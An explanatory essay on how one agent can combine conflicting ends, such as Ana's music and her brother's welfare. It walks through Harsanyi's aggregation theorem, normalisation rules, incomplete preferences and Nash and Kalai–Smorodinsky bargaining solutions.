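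For a single choice, the variant requires little more of Ana than staying on the frontier. It constrains a series of choices more, because she must use the same weights throughout. Suppose she faces the same three options in each of two decades, and that each end's utilities for the two decades add up. If she moves away for the first decade and stays home for the second, she gets (100, 50). If instead she divides her time in one decade, and in the other tosses a coin between dividing her time and moving away, her expected utilities are (110, 60), which is better for both ends. The first plan is wasteful because moving away is best only if r is at most 1.5, and staying home only if r is at least 4, so no single ratio of weights supports both choices.

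The variant still relies on expected utility within each end. It assumes that a coin toss between two policies scores halfway between them on every value, as the independence axiom guarantees. If certainty had special value under one of Ana's ends, as it does for many people facing Allais's urn, a toss might score less than halfway, and the argument from convexity could fail. The variant also assumes that she can plan her choices together and keep to the plan. Wei Dai objected in the comments that a person might need different weights for different sets of options.

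### Ends that an agent pursues step by step

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, extended Harsanyi's result to sequences of decisions. They worked in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to collect as much reward as it can, and a reward function sets the reward for each action in each situation. If the program has several objectives, each with its own reward function, its designer needs a rule for ranking policies that serve them to different degrees. Skalse and Abate proved that if any single reward function can produce the same ranking as that rule, then a weighted sum of the separate reward functions can.

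Harsanyi's own theorem doesn't establish this, because it covers a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. A program that keeps acting may have infinitely many possible histories, and its policies can produce only some of the lotteries over them. The theorem doesn't hold in general under these looser conditions, so Skalse and Abate had to use the structure of sequential decisions to prove their version.

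They also showed that several natural rules can't be reduced to a single reward, except in trivial cases. One rule is to maximise the most important objective and use the others only to break ties. Another is to maximise whichever objective scores lowest, and a third is to maximise one objective once another has reached a minimum level. Suppose Ana can either practise or phone her brother each evening, and wants to do as well as possible on whichever end she has served less. Her best choice tonight depends on what she did on earlier evenings, which a reward based only on tonight's situation and action can't reflect.

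Ana can't follow one of these rules and also describe herself as maximising a single fixed reward, evening by evening. This doesn't show that the rules are irrational. They can still rank policies, and a designer can write special algorithms to follow them.

### Do the utilities measure how well an end is served?

The numbers in the sum come from preferences between lotteries. Amartya Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, argued that Harsanyi had therefore not proved his claim that the goodness of a society is the sum of its members' well-being.

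Their objection applies to ends too. Suppose Ana can measure her musical achievement directly, for example by the share of the music she hopes to write that she would finish. Staying home scores 0, moving away scores 100 and dividing her time scores 70. On the utility scale for her music, dividing her time still scores 40. The two scales rank the options in the same order but space them differently. If r is 1 and she adds utilities, moving away beats dividing her time by 100 to 80. If she instead adds achievement to her brother's welfare one for one, dividing her time wins by 110 to 100. She is choosing between certainties, yet the answer depends on whether she uses numbers derived from her attitude to gambles.

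Sen complained that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such", but only linearity. Weymark added that even the linearity depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Ana could keep the same overall preference and describe it in terms of achievement instead of utility. Overall utility would still be the sum of a part for music and a part for her brother, but the music part would no longer rise in proportion to achievement. On this view, Harsanyi proved only that a sum can represent certain preferences.

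Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that the theorem leaves the weights between people open, but rejects the complaint about the scale for each person. The complaint depends on "well-being" already referring to a definite quantity, which von Neumann–Morgenstern utility might fail to match, and Greaves thinks the term probably doesn't refer to one. She compares it to "twice as big" when used of cubic packages. Everyone agrees which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume. Whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide has no answer until someone chooses one of these. Harsanyi could likewise choose to measure well-being by utility, and so make a vague term precise without changing the subject.

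Critics could answer Greaves by producing an independent scale, and she considers three candidates. One counts the distinguishable steps between two levels of happiness, and another uses whatever physical quantity in the brain turns out to determine happiness. Both assume that happiness is all that matters to well-being, and neither has to correspond to how much a change matters. The third assumes that the parts of a good life are separable, so that the ranking of two lives doesn't depend on the parts they share. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1960 that separability, with some modest further assumptions, makes value additive without using lotteries, as the blog post *Harsanyi's trick* explains. But Greaves doubts that the parts of a life are separable. She argues that utility is at least a good candidate, because it comes from judgements about what is better and so has some connection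 to how much a change matters.

Fleurbaey and Mongin, by contrast, grant Sen his independent scale. They imagine an observer who can already measure everyone's well-being and who ranks riskless outcomes by the unweighted sum. They then assume that this observer can extend the ranking to lotteries without violating the axioms or Pareto indifference. It follows that the independent measures are themselves von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

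Suppose, for example, that Ana ranks risk-free options by adding her musical achievement to her brother's welfare, and that her options vary continuously. If she gains ten units of achievement and her brother loses ten units of welfare, the total is unchanged, wherever she starts. Her overall utility must then be unchanged too, so ten units of achievement must always add the same amount to it. Her utility for music therefore rises linearly with achievement, and an achievement of 70 can't have a utility of 40. If Ana gave it that utility, she would have to stop ranking options by this sum or give up one of Harsanyi's premises.

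Greaves objects that the independent measures in this argument have no definite meaning, so a theorem about them is only uninterpreted mathematics. If she is right, Sen's objection has no definite meaning either, and Harsanyi needs no defence against it. If she is wrong, Fleurbaey and Mongin's theorem is a reply to anyone who adds up well-being when there is no risk. It is not a reply to someone who has an independent measure and thinks the worse-off end should get priority, because that person would already reject the plain sum. As Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge, it also doesn't work against someone who rejects the axioms or the Pareto condition for choices under risk.

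Some ends have a more obvious measure than well-being does. Ana can count her finished compositions, or the months her brother spends out of hospital. But a count doesn't measure how well an end is served, because the tenth composition may matter less to her than the first. She also needs to judge how much each addition matters, and one way is to ask what risks she would take for it. To that extent, Greaves's reply works for ends as well.

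The dispute has practical consequences when Ana has not settled how much risk to take on behalf of an end. The scale for music can change what she does if she is using the sum to form an overall preference, whereas if she already has a coherent one, changing the scale changes only how she describes it. Suppose she decides to be more cautious about her music, which raises the utility of dividing her time from 40 to 70 and leaves staying home at 0 and moving away at 100. Dividing her time is now best for any r between 0.75 and 7, instead of between 1.5 and 4. Her attitude to risk has made compromise more attractive, even though none of her three options involves any risk.

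According to a comment by Nebel on an introduction to the theorem, the philosopher John Broome holds that Harsanyi's conclusion itself provides a way to compare benefits to different people. When we judge that one person's benefit counts for more than another's, we are already comparing them, so we don't need a separate measurement first. If this is also right for ends, Ana can set r by judging whether moving away would do more for her music than staying home would do for her brother. But r would then only record her judgement, so she couldn't use it to justify that judgement.

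## Where could the weights between ends come from?

Harsanyi's theorem gives Ana the form of a rule but no value for r, the worth of one unit of her brother's welfare in units of music. She could calculate r from the utilities themselves by normalisation, which puts both ends on a common scale. Or she could ask how much she cares about each end. If neither method settles r, she can do without weights and act only where her ends agree.

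### Giving every end the same range

The best-known normalisation sets each end's worst option at 0 and its best at 1, and then adds the scores. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, studied this rule for societies. Applied to Ana, it gives:

| | Music | Brother's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay home | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Divide her time | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Move away | 1 | 0 | 1 |

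A hundred units of music now count for as much as 50 units of her brother's welfare, so r is 2 and Ana divides her time.

Dhillon and Mertens derived the rule from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. Their main change lets the overall preference depend on how strongly each individual prefers one option to another, which Arrow's pairwise condition forbids. Judging that strength requires comparing the two options with other alternatives as well as with each other.

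Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, reach the same rule by steps that are easier to follow. They assume Harsanyi's premises, with a Pareto condition, and measure every individual's utility from 0 to 1. They then add three axioms about the weights, given here with ends in place of individuals:

1. Separability: the rate of exchange between two ends depends only on those two ends' preferences. An end can't gain weight because it differs from all the others.
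2. Invariance: some options are redundant, because a single lottery over the other options is exactly as good for every end. If the ends' preferences change only in which lottery matches a redundant option, the rates of exchange stay the same.
3. Anonymity: the rule treats all ends alike.

With separability, each end's weight can depend only on its own preferences. Invariance then makes that weight the same whatever the end favours, and anonymity makes all the weights equal. Ana's commute to a distant orchestra is redundant because it matched a coin toss between staying and moving. The proof requires at least three individuals and more than six times as many alternatives as individuals, so it doesn't cover an agent with two ends.

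### How anonymity produces equal weights

In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) prove an impossibility result that does cover two ends. They require the overall preference to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, strong Pareto and anonymity, and they limit the information a rule may use in two ways. First, the ranking of the options on the menu must not depend on anyone's preferences over options outside it. Second, removing an option from the menu must not change the ranking of the rest, a condition called menu independence. Together these two limits imply Arrow's pairwise condition, and no rule satisfies all five requirements.

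Peitler and Schlag therefore relax one limit at a time, but only for options that are not "comparable". An option is comparable to a set of others if, on each end's scale, it is exactly as good as some lottery over them, though the lottery may differ between ends. Ana's option of dividing her time is comparable to her other two options because each end's scale already matches it with a lottery between them.

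If menu independence applies only to comparable options, the only rule left is to scale each end from 0 to 1 on the current menu and add. If menu independence applies in full and the other limit applies only to comparable options, the only rule left scales each end over all alternatives possible in the setting. Both theorems assume at least eight possible alternatives when there are two ends. With four or fewer, other rules also satisfy the axioms.

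Ana's case shows how the proof works. Moving away is best for her music and worst for her brother, and staying home is the reverse. The two options differ only in which end does well, and anonymity, together with the other axioms, implies that this difference doesn't matter. Ana must therefore be indifferent between them, so 100 = 50r and r = 2. Dividing her time is comparable to these two options, so having it on the menu doesn't affect the result.

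Anonymity is attractive when applied to people because fairness requires it, but it is much harder to defend when applied to ends. If Ana also wanted a tidy desk for its own sake, this rule would give the full range of tidiness the same weight as the full range of her brother's welfare. The result also depends on how she counts her ends, as it did under majority rule. If she splits music into performing and composing, r falls to 1 and she moves away.

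Anonymity also requires comparing the preferences individuals have with preferences they might have had, and Hurley's reply to Arrow suggests that an end couldn't have had different preferences. Karni and Weymark (2024) need only one set of preferences. They add to Harsanyi's axioms an impartiality axiom for pairs of lotteries over which two individuals have conflicting preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. But this yields relative utilitarianism only if preferences are equally strong when they span equal fractions of each individual's range, and someone who cares far more about her brother than about her desk has no reason to accept that.

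### Equal variance

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord look for a better common scale in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They write mainly about someone who is unsure which moral theory is true, but suggest that their methods might also combine goods that are hard to compare, such as human welfare and the environment. Their guiding idea is equal say, which means that two theories should have equal influence over a person's decisions if she has equal credence in them.

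They argue that equal ranges violate this idea. Their character Sophie has 99 per cent credence in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1 per cent credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. With equal ranges, the lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as the ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so she must tell the truth. The absolutist theory sorts almost all options into two groups, and its whole range is at stake whenever she could lie. On the utilitarian theory, the options in ordinary life differ by only a tiny fraction of the range. Ends can differ in the same way. A promise is either kept or broken, whereas most of Ana's choices affect her brother only slightly compared with the best and worst that could happen to him.

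Equal variance avoids giving so much influence to the extremes. If every option had the same score on an end, that end would not affect the choice, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues measure an end's influence by how far its scores are from the nearest set of equal scores. With three options, we can plot an end's scores as a point in three-dimensional space. The point for music is (0, 40, 100), which is 71.2 units from the nearest point with equal scores, (46⅔, 46⅔, 46⅔). The point for her brother's welfare is (50, 40, 0), which is 37.4 units from the nearest such point, (30, 30, 30). To make the distances equal, Ana has to multiply her brother's scores by about 1.9, so r is about 1.9 and she again divides her time. For a given number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, so equal distances mean equal variances.

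Other measures of distance lead to other rules. If distance is the largest gap between an end's scores and the equal scores, the rule equalises ranges. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right choice, so they offer a second argument, based on voting power. Suppose we don't yet know how a person divides her credence among theories, and we add a tiny amount of credence to one of them. This might change what she does, and so improve the outcome by that theory's own standard. If the expected improvement must be the same whichever theory gets the extra credence, the rule has to equalise variances. If only the chance of changing her decision must be the same, the rule has to equalise the average gap between pairs of options.

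The authors tentatively prefer variance because it is the only measure that both arguments can support. A collaborator on the work, however, wrote in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that it had "in a certain sense" failed.

With her three options, Ana divides her time under every method that the article discusses, including two that its authors reject for treating mirror-image theories unequally. The methods give values of r between about 1.6 and 2.7. Her decision depends far more on which options she includes than on which method she uses.

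### An option that nobody would take

Suppose Ana had another option, worth (0, −150), which is to stay at home and throw away her brother's medicine. All her other options are better for her brother and no worse for her music. But adding this one increases the range of his welfare from 50 to 200, so equalizing the ranges now gives r = 0.5 instead of 2.

| | Total when r = 2 | Total when r = 0.5 |
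|---|---|---|
| Stay home | 100 | 25 |
| Divide her time | 120 | 60 |
| Move away | 100 | 100 |
| Throw away the medicine | −300 | −75 |

Ana now moves away from her brother because she has an opportunity to harm him, which she would never take. Equal variance has almost the same effect, since it reduces r to about 0.51.

Peitler and Schlag's axioms allow this. Throwing away the medicine is worse for her brother than any lottery over the other options, so it isn't comparable to them, and the weakened form of menu independence doesn't apply to it. Peitler and Schlag defend using such information with an example about five kindergarten children. In one outcome, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. In the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If each child's scale covers only these two outcomes, equal ranges favour the extra toy by four children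 to one. If the scales also cover outcomes in which each of the other children dies, they show how little one toy matters.

So an outcome that nobody would choose can help show what is at stake. But in this example it doesn't matter whether anyone could bring about the other deaths. Likewise, gaining access to the medicine teaches Ana nothing about how important her brother's welfare is. The example supports a scale that always includes terrible outcomes, rather than one that changes when they become available.

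One way to protect the scale is to calculate it only from options on the Pareto frontier. Throwing away the medicine is not on the frontier, so r stays at 2. But suppose Ana could also sell the medicine and buy a slightly better instrument, an option worth (101, −150). This option is on the frontier because nothing else is as good for her music. It reduces r to about 0.5, and she moves away. If the instrument had brought her music only to 100, the option would have been off the frontier and had no effect, so her decision depends on one unit of music in an option she would never choose.

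If Ana recalculates the scale for each menu, a choice between two options also becomes a count of the ends on each side, because each end gives 1 to the option it ranks higher and 0 to the other. Music and her brother's welfare would tie whenever they ranked two options differently, however much was at stake. With her friendships as a third end, the cycle among Leeds, York and Hull would return. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every statistical normalisation can produce cycles if a person applies it separately to each choice.

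### Scales that cover more than the menu

The philosopher Andrew Sepielli suggested calculating the scale from all conceivable options, so that it would be the same for every choice. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object that an option's value may depend on what else is available. For example, taking an apple from a bowl may be rude if it is the last one but not if there are two.

They prefer to equalise the theories' average variance across all the sets of options that a person might face. The average weights each set by the probability that the person would have given to facing it before she had any evidence. This prevents the cycles and allows a decision to matter much more to one theory than to another, which equalising variance within each set does not. But people rarely know where an option lies among all the options they might have faced. The proposal is meant to describe what makes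 a choice correct, not to give people a method they could follow. Even so, Ana's r would depend on the probabilities she once gave to facing choices that never arose.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, raises a problem for equal ranges on a scale that covers everything a person can imagine. His character Michael keeps thinking of more horrible ways for life to go. Each new horror becomes the 0 of his scale and raises the utility of everything above it, including a lemon ice cream. But he can't make his ice cream better by imagining something worse. Under the same rule, if Ana imagined new disasters for her brother, the range of his welfare would grow and r would fall, so worrying about him more would lead her to give less weight to his everyday welfare.

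Peitler and Schlag avoid this by including only the alternatives that are possible in a given setting, such as a market in which no price can fall below the cost of production. They recommend this scale for public policy and the menu's own scale for bargaining. They also warn that a planner who could choose the context freely could justify almost any decision. Few settings in Ana's life have such clear limits, so she would have considerable freedom to choose the context.

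### How much the agent cares

All these methods ignore how much each end matters to Ana, which she may already know. Pettigrew argues that the strength of a desire is a real psychological quantity, and that we can usually measure it by the risks a person will take to satisfy the desire. He quotes Harsanyi's example of someone who risks his life to escape from a despotic government and go to university. Risk-taking can understate the strength of a desire, since someone may want a thing badly and still be too timid to gamble for it. But disappointment is also evidence of how strong a desire is, so Ana doesn't have to rely on risks alone.

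Comparing one person's desires with another's is harder, because the risks someone takes show only how his own desires compare with each other. Harsanyi's solution was for an observer to imagine being each person in turn and ask, for example, whether she would rather be Ben with one outcome or Camille with another. Ana doesn't have to imagine being anyone else, because both ends are hers. She can give up some of one for some of the other, and notice which loss she minds more.

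Her preferences would reveal r, but she can't start from a preference about moving away if that is what she is trying to decide. She can start from choices she is sure about. Suppose she once turned down a tour worth 30 units to her music because it would have lowered her brother's welfare by 10 units, and she would do the same again. Then r is at least 3. Suppose she also took a weekend job that gained 20 units for her music and lowered his welfare by 6, and she has never regretted it. Then r is at most 3⅓. Dividing her time is best for every r in this range, so these two choices are enough to settle her current decision.

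For the inference to work, Ana has to place the tour and the job on the same two scales as the move, which she can do by comparing lotteries with respect to one end at a time. She also has to trade the ends at the same rate in each choice, as Harsanyi's theorem requires. Her past decisions must reflect what she cares about, not pressure from her family or the order in which the offers arrived. If one confident choice implied that r was above 3 and another that it was below 2, no single r would fit both.

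### Weighting past and future selves

What a person cares about can also change. Pettigrew's character Aneri is choosing between jobs as a police officer and a conservation officer. She values conformity only slightly more than self-direction, so police work would frustrate her as she is now. But she expects that it would make her value conformity more, and that she would then find it slightly more fulfilling than she would now find conservation. Pettigrew treats her as a group of past, present and future selves, with the present self choosing for all of them. In his view, she should use her current beliefs about what will happen, but evaluate each outcome by a weighted average of the utilities that all her selves would give it.

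This requires a common scale for the different selves. Aneri can't fix one by finding outcomes that she values equally before and after the change, because a full description of any outcome includes her job, and she will come to see every job differently. Pettigrew suggests that she compare differences in value instead. She might judge that joining the police would raise the value she gives to life as an officer by as much as she now values chocolate ice cream over vanilla. Two such judgements fix the zero and the unit of her future scale. Ana's two ends need only a common unit, because she has both ends whatever she chooses, so moving the zero of either scale adds the same amount to every option. But Aneri's police self exists only if she joins the police, so moving that self's zero could change which job ranks highest.

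Pettigrew finds few rational constraints on how much weight each self should get. Following Derek Parfit, he suggests that a person give more weight to the selves with whom she is more closely connected, through shared memories, beliefs or values, or because one self made sacrifices that benefit another. In his example, Blandine spent years wanting to be a musician and gave up time with her friends to practise and study. That work has earned her a university place, but she has recently lost interest in music and wants to study physics. Pettigrew argues that she may give her old desires some weight, though some philosophers think they should count for nothing. He compares her to a young woman who considers the wishes of a dead grandmother who gave up a great deal for her education. He also argues that people are sometimes obliged to give some weight to past selves who made such sacrifices,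 but thinks that constraints of this kind are closer to moral requirements than to rational ones.

Peitler and Schlag also apply their rule to a person's selves at different times. They give each self the same range and then the same weight. Pettigrew denies that rationality requires equal weights, because equal weights could alienate some people from their own decisions.

Ana's choice could depend on the weights. Suppose her r is now 2 but was 0.5 when she was a student, and a unit of music matters as much to her now as it did then. If she gives her student self a third of the weight, the average r is 1.5, and moving away ties with dividing her time. If she gives it more than a third, she moves away.

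In this example, both selves already had a value for r. Each of Pettigrew's selves has a utility function that already combines its ends. His account can therefore help Ana if she has changed her mind about how much her brother's welfare matters compared with her music, but not if she has never had a view.

### Acting only on unanimity

If Ana has no view about r, she can decide to prefer one option to another only when it is a Pareto improvement. She then prefers dividing her time to the 60–40 lottery between staying and moving, and prefers anything else on her menu to throwing away the medicine. She has no preference among staying home, dividing her time and moving away, but she isn't indifferent among them either. If she were indifferent between staying and moving, a small improvement to staying, from (0, 50) to (0, 51), would make her prefer staying. Under unanimity it doesn't, because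 moving is still better for her music.

Her preferences are transitive but incomplete. They also don't depend on the units of either scale, or on whether a terrible option is available.

Economists represent such an agent by a set of utility functions. In this model, she finds one lottery at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. Ana's set contains the weighted sum for each possible value of r. In 2015 Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon extended Harsanyi's theorem to agents of this kind. According to *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura 2026), the extended theorem shows that if the overall preference respects the Pareto condition, every function in the agent's set is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions. The set can be as large or as small as she likes. If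 Ana is sure only that r is between 2 and 5, she can rule out moving away, because dividing her time is better for every value in that range. But she has no preference between dividing her time and staying home, because which of them is better changes when r is 4.

An end may also leave some pairs of options unranked. Her brother's welfare, for example, might not rank a risky cure against a dependable treatment. Suppose the treatment would leave Ana more time for music, so that it ranks higher on that end. The ordinary Pareto condition doesn't apply, because only one of the two ends ranks the treatment at least as high as the cure. Kurata and Nakamura propose a further condition: if no end ranks one option at least as high as another, the agent shouldn't either. Neither of Ana's ends ranks the cure at least as high as the treatment, so under this condition she may prefer the treatment or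 reserve judgement, but she may not judge the cure to be at least as good.

They prove that this condition stops an agent from ignoring some of what her ends leave open. Suppose that the welfare of Ana's brother is compatible with both a cautious and a bold attitude to risk. Under the ordinary Pareto condition, Ana could build her set entirely from the cautious utility function. Kurata and Nakamura's condition requires her set to contain some weighted sum for each combination of the utility functions that her ends leave open, so it must also contain one for the bold attitude. The weights remain free, and an end's weight in a particular sum may be zero. The proof assumes that there are two outcomes that all these functions rank in the same order, such as dividing her time and throwing away the medicine.

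John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes how an agent with incomplete preferences might act as a committee of subagents, each with a utility function and the power to veto any change from the current state. If Ana lives at home, the subagent for her brother's welfare vetoes moving away. If she has already moved, the subagent for her music vetoes going back. If her present routine is worth (40, 30), neither subagent vetoes dividing her time, so she does. Her choice therefore depends on where she starts, even though her preferences are the same in all three cases.

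## How do bargaining rules settle a conflict between ends?

A veto lets a subagent block a change for the worse, but there may be many changes that neither subagent would block. Suppose Ana's present routine is so disorganised that it serves neither of her ends and is worth (0, 0). Every point on her Pareto frontier is at least as good for both ends, so vetoes don't determine which one she should choose.

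Bargaining theory is about this choice. A bargaining solution is a rule that selects one point from a feasible set, given a disagreement point, which is the utilities the parties get if they don't agree. Here Ana's disagreement point is (0, 0), and adding it to her feasible set doesn't change the frontier. It isn't obvious, though, what should serve as the disagreement point for the ends of one person.

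### Nash's bargaining problem

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked how much two parties, such as an employer and a trade union, should each expect to gain when they can cooperate in more than one way. He assumed that they are rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. Each has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, which equals zero if they don't cooperate.

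In Nash's main example, Bill and Jack can swap belongings but have no money. Under Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so a rule that maximized the sum of their gains would leave it with Bill, who would then gain 14 while Jack gained 4. Nash's rule maximizes the product of their gains, so Jack gets the ball, because 12 × 5 = 60 is more than 14 × 4 = 56.

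*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) describes two ways to read such a rule. Nash meant his to describe what rational bargainers would do. Others read a bargaining solution as an arbitrator's advice, which is closer to what Ana needs.

An arbitrator could also use a normalised sum, but that can leave one party worse off than if there had been no compromise. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives an example with two agents who would each get 0 without a compromise. If the arbitrator scales their utilities to have equal variance and maximises the sum, one agent gets −1 and the other gets 3, so the first has no reason to agree. The Nash solution and the alternatives that Kalai and others proposed never leave a party worse off than at the disagreement point.

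### The four axioms

Nash derived his rule from conditions that a solution should meet:

1. Pareto optimality: the solution is on the Pareto frontier.
2. Symmetry: if the problem looks the same when the two parties change places, they get equal gains.
3. Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of a party's utility function doesn't change which option or lottery the rule selects.
4. Contraction consistency: if the feasible set shrinks but still contains the solution, and the disagreement point stays the same, the solution stays the same.

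Nash didn't list scale invariance separately, because he treated the choice of utility function as arbitrary from the start. He took symmetry to express equal bargaining skill. He defended contraction consistency by imagining two people who would settle on a certain bargain if they had many to choose from. They should be willing to agree in advance not to pursue some of the other bargains, and should still settle on the same one from the smaller set.

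### From the axioms to a product

The only rule that satisfies all four axioms is to maximise the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. For Ana, the product is 1,600 if she divides her time and 0 if she stays home or moves away. It is largest, at about 1,667, at the point (50, 33⅓), which she reaches through a lottery with a five-sixths chance of dividing her time and a one-sixth chance of moving away.

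The proof works backwards from that point:

1. Only one feasible point has the largest product. If two points tied, the point halfway between them would have a larger product, and it would be feasible because the parties can use lotteries.
2. Change the units so that this point becomes (1, 1). Ana measures music in units of 50 and her brother's welfare in units of 33⅓. Staying home is now (0, 1.5), dividing her time is (0.8, 1.2) and moving away is (2, 0).
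3. No feasible point now has coordinates that add up to more than 2. If one did, a small enough step from (1, 1) towards it would increase the product, but (1, 1) already has the largest product. Ana's three options add up to 1.5, 2 and 2.
4. Her feasible set therefore fits inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). This triangle is symmetric, so if every point in it were feasible, symmetry and Pareto optimality would require (1, 1).
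5. Now remove the points in the triangle that Ana can't reach. Since (1, 1) is still there, contraction consistency requires the rule to select it from her actual feasible set. In her original units, it is (50, 33⅓).

At this point, a small shift along the frontier adds the same percentage to one gain as it takes from the other. One more unit of music adds 2 per cent to a gain of 50, and it takes two-thirds of a unit from her brother's welfare, which is 2 per cent of a gain of 33⅓. Okasha's comparison of percentage gains and losses needed a natural zero, which the disagreement point provides.

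In 1988 the economist Terje Lensberg showed that another condition can replace contraction consistency in the proof, so someone who doubts contraction consistency can still reach the same rule. Suppose several parties have reached a solution, and then some keep what they have while the others bargain again over what remains. Lensberg's condition requires the second round to give everyone the same as the first. Treutlein finds this condition very appealing. It would be convenient for a person with many ends, because Ana could treat her friendships as settled and reconsider only her music and her brother's welfare. Maximizing a product meets the condition because, with one factor fixed, the whole product is largest when the product of the other factors is largest.

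### Unequal shares

Symmetry is harder to defend for ends than for bargainers of equal skill. Like anonymity, it would give a tidy desk the same standing as Ana's brother. Without symmetry, the other axioms allow a whole family of rules, the weighted or asymmetric Nash solutions. Each one raises the parties' gains to fixed powers before multiplying them. For Ana, it maximises

(gain in music)^p × (gain in her brother's welfare)^(1 − p),

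where p is between 0 and 1. The original rule is the case where p is one half.

| p | Selected point | What Ana does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (20, 45) | Tosses a coin between staying home and dividing her time |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | (40, 40) | Divides her time |
| 0.5 | (50, 33.3) | Takes a one-sixth chance of moving away, and otherwise divides her time |
| 0.7 | (70, 20) | Tosses a coin between dividing her time and moving away |
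| 1 | (100, 0) | Moves away |

As the relative weight of music rises, a weighted sum keeps selecting (40, 40) until r reaches 1.5, then jumps to (100, 0), whereas the Nash solution moves gradually along the edge as p rises. Unlike the weights, the exponents don't depend on the units. If Ana doubles her brother's scale, she multiplies every product by the same number, so their order doesn't change.

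But exponents, like weights, have to be chosen. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply the rule to a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, and use her credence in each theory as its exponent. The result is then the same whether she lists a theory once or lists it as two identical theories and divides her credence between them, because x^a × x^b = x^(a + b). Ana could likewise divide music's exponent between performing and composing, but she would first have to decide how large that exponent should be. If she instead gave performing, composing and her brother's welfare an exponent of a third each, she would end up at (66.7, 22.2).

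### Kalai and Smorodinsky's alternative

Adding an option can make one party worse off under the Nash solution. Suppose Ana could stay home, move away or take a part-time post abroad worth (70, 25), but could not divide her time. The Nash solution would be to take the post. If she could also divide her time, the Nash solution would shift to (60, 30), a lottery between dividing her time and taking the post. Music would lose 10 units, even though the best possible outcome for each end would be the same as before.

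In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) kept Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance, but replaced contraction consistency with individual monotonicity. They showed that these four axioms lead to a different rule. Individual monotonicity means that a party must not lose when the feasible set grows without changing the other party's best possible gain. A party's best possible gain is the most it can get without taking anyone below the disagreement point.

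Their rule gives each party the same fraction of its best possible gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Ana's music could gain at most 100 and her brother's welfare at most 50, so music must gain twice as much. The largest feasible gains in that ratio are (57.1, 28.6), or 57.1 per cent of the maximum for each. She achieves them by taking a two-sevenths chance of moving away and otherwise dividing her time. In the example of the part-time post, the option of dividing her time raises both gains, from (58.3, 29.2) to (60, 30).

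The proof of this rule starts from a symmetric set smaller than the feasible set and enlarges it, whereas Nash's proof starts from a larger one and shrinks it. If each end's best possible gain counts as 1, the proposed solution for Ana is (0.571, 0.571). The set with corners at that point, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) is symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto optimality select (0.571, 0.571) from it. Adding the rest of Ana's feasible points leaves the best possible gains at 1, so by individual monotonicity neither end can lose. Since the point is on her frontier, neither can gain unless the other loses, so the solution remains (0.571, 0.571).

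The disagreement between the two rules is easiest to see when one party's prospects get worse. Suppose the music school that Ana would move to attend starts allocating places by ballot, so that her chance of getting in is at most one in three. Her music can then reach at most 60, if she enters the ballot and divides her time if she loses. The Nash solution stays at (50, 33.3) because it requires only a one-sixth chance of moving. The original Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires a two-sevenths chance, so it is also still available, but the solution shifts to (44.4, 37.0) because the rule gives each end an equal fraction of its maximum, and the maximum for music has fallen.

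Whether music should lose here depends on whether its best possible gain gives it a legitimate claim. A person who gives up large prospects might reasonably ask for something in return, and would have a weaker case if the prospects had been small. Treutlein rejects this idea of fairness because he thinks fairness between two parties means splitting the gains equally or according to their power, and that an equal split makes sense only when there is a common currency such as money. The argument for using the best possible gain is weaker still for ends. Ana learns nothing about how much music or her brother matters to her from losing the chance of a guaranteed place, and neither rule would have had her take the place for certain.

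Treutlein also objects to how the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule treats three parties dividing one unit of surplus when two of them want exactly the same thing, so that whatever one of the two gets, the other gets too. The rule gives half the surplus to the pair and half to the third party, as if the pair were one party. The Nash solution gives the pair two-thirds. If the parties are people, he is probably right that two of them should count for more than one. But if they are ends, this is an advantage of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, because Ana shouldn't be able to change her decision by listing her music twice. The weighted Nash solution has the same advantage if she divides the exponent for music between the two entries.

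### Equal gains

In 1977 Ehud Kalai described the egalitarian solution, which makes the parties' gains equal and as large as possible. For Ana it is (40, 40), so she divides her time for certain. The solution doesn't depend on each party's maximum, so it stays at (40, 40) even if music can't exceed 60.

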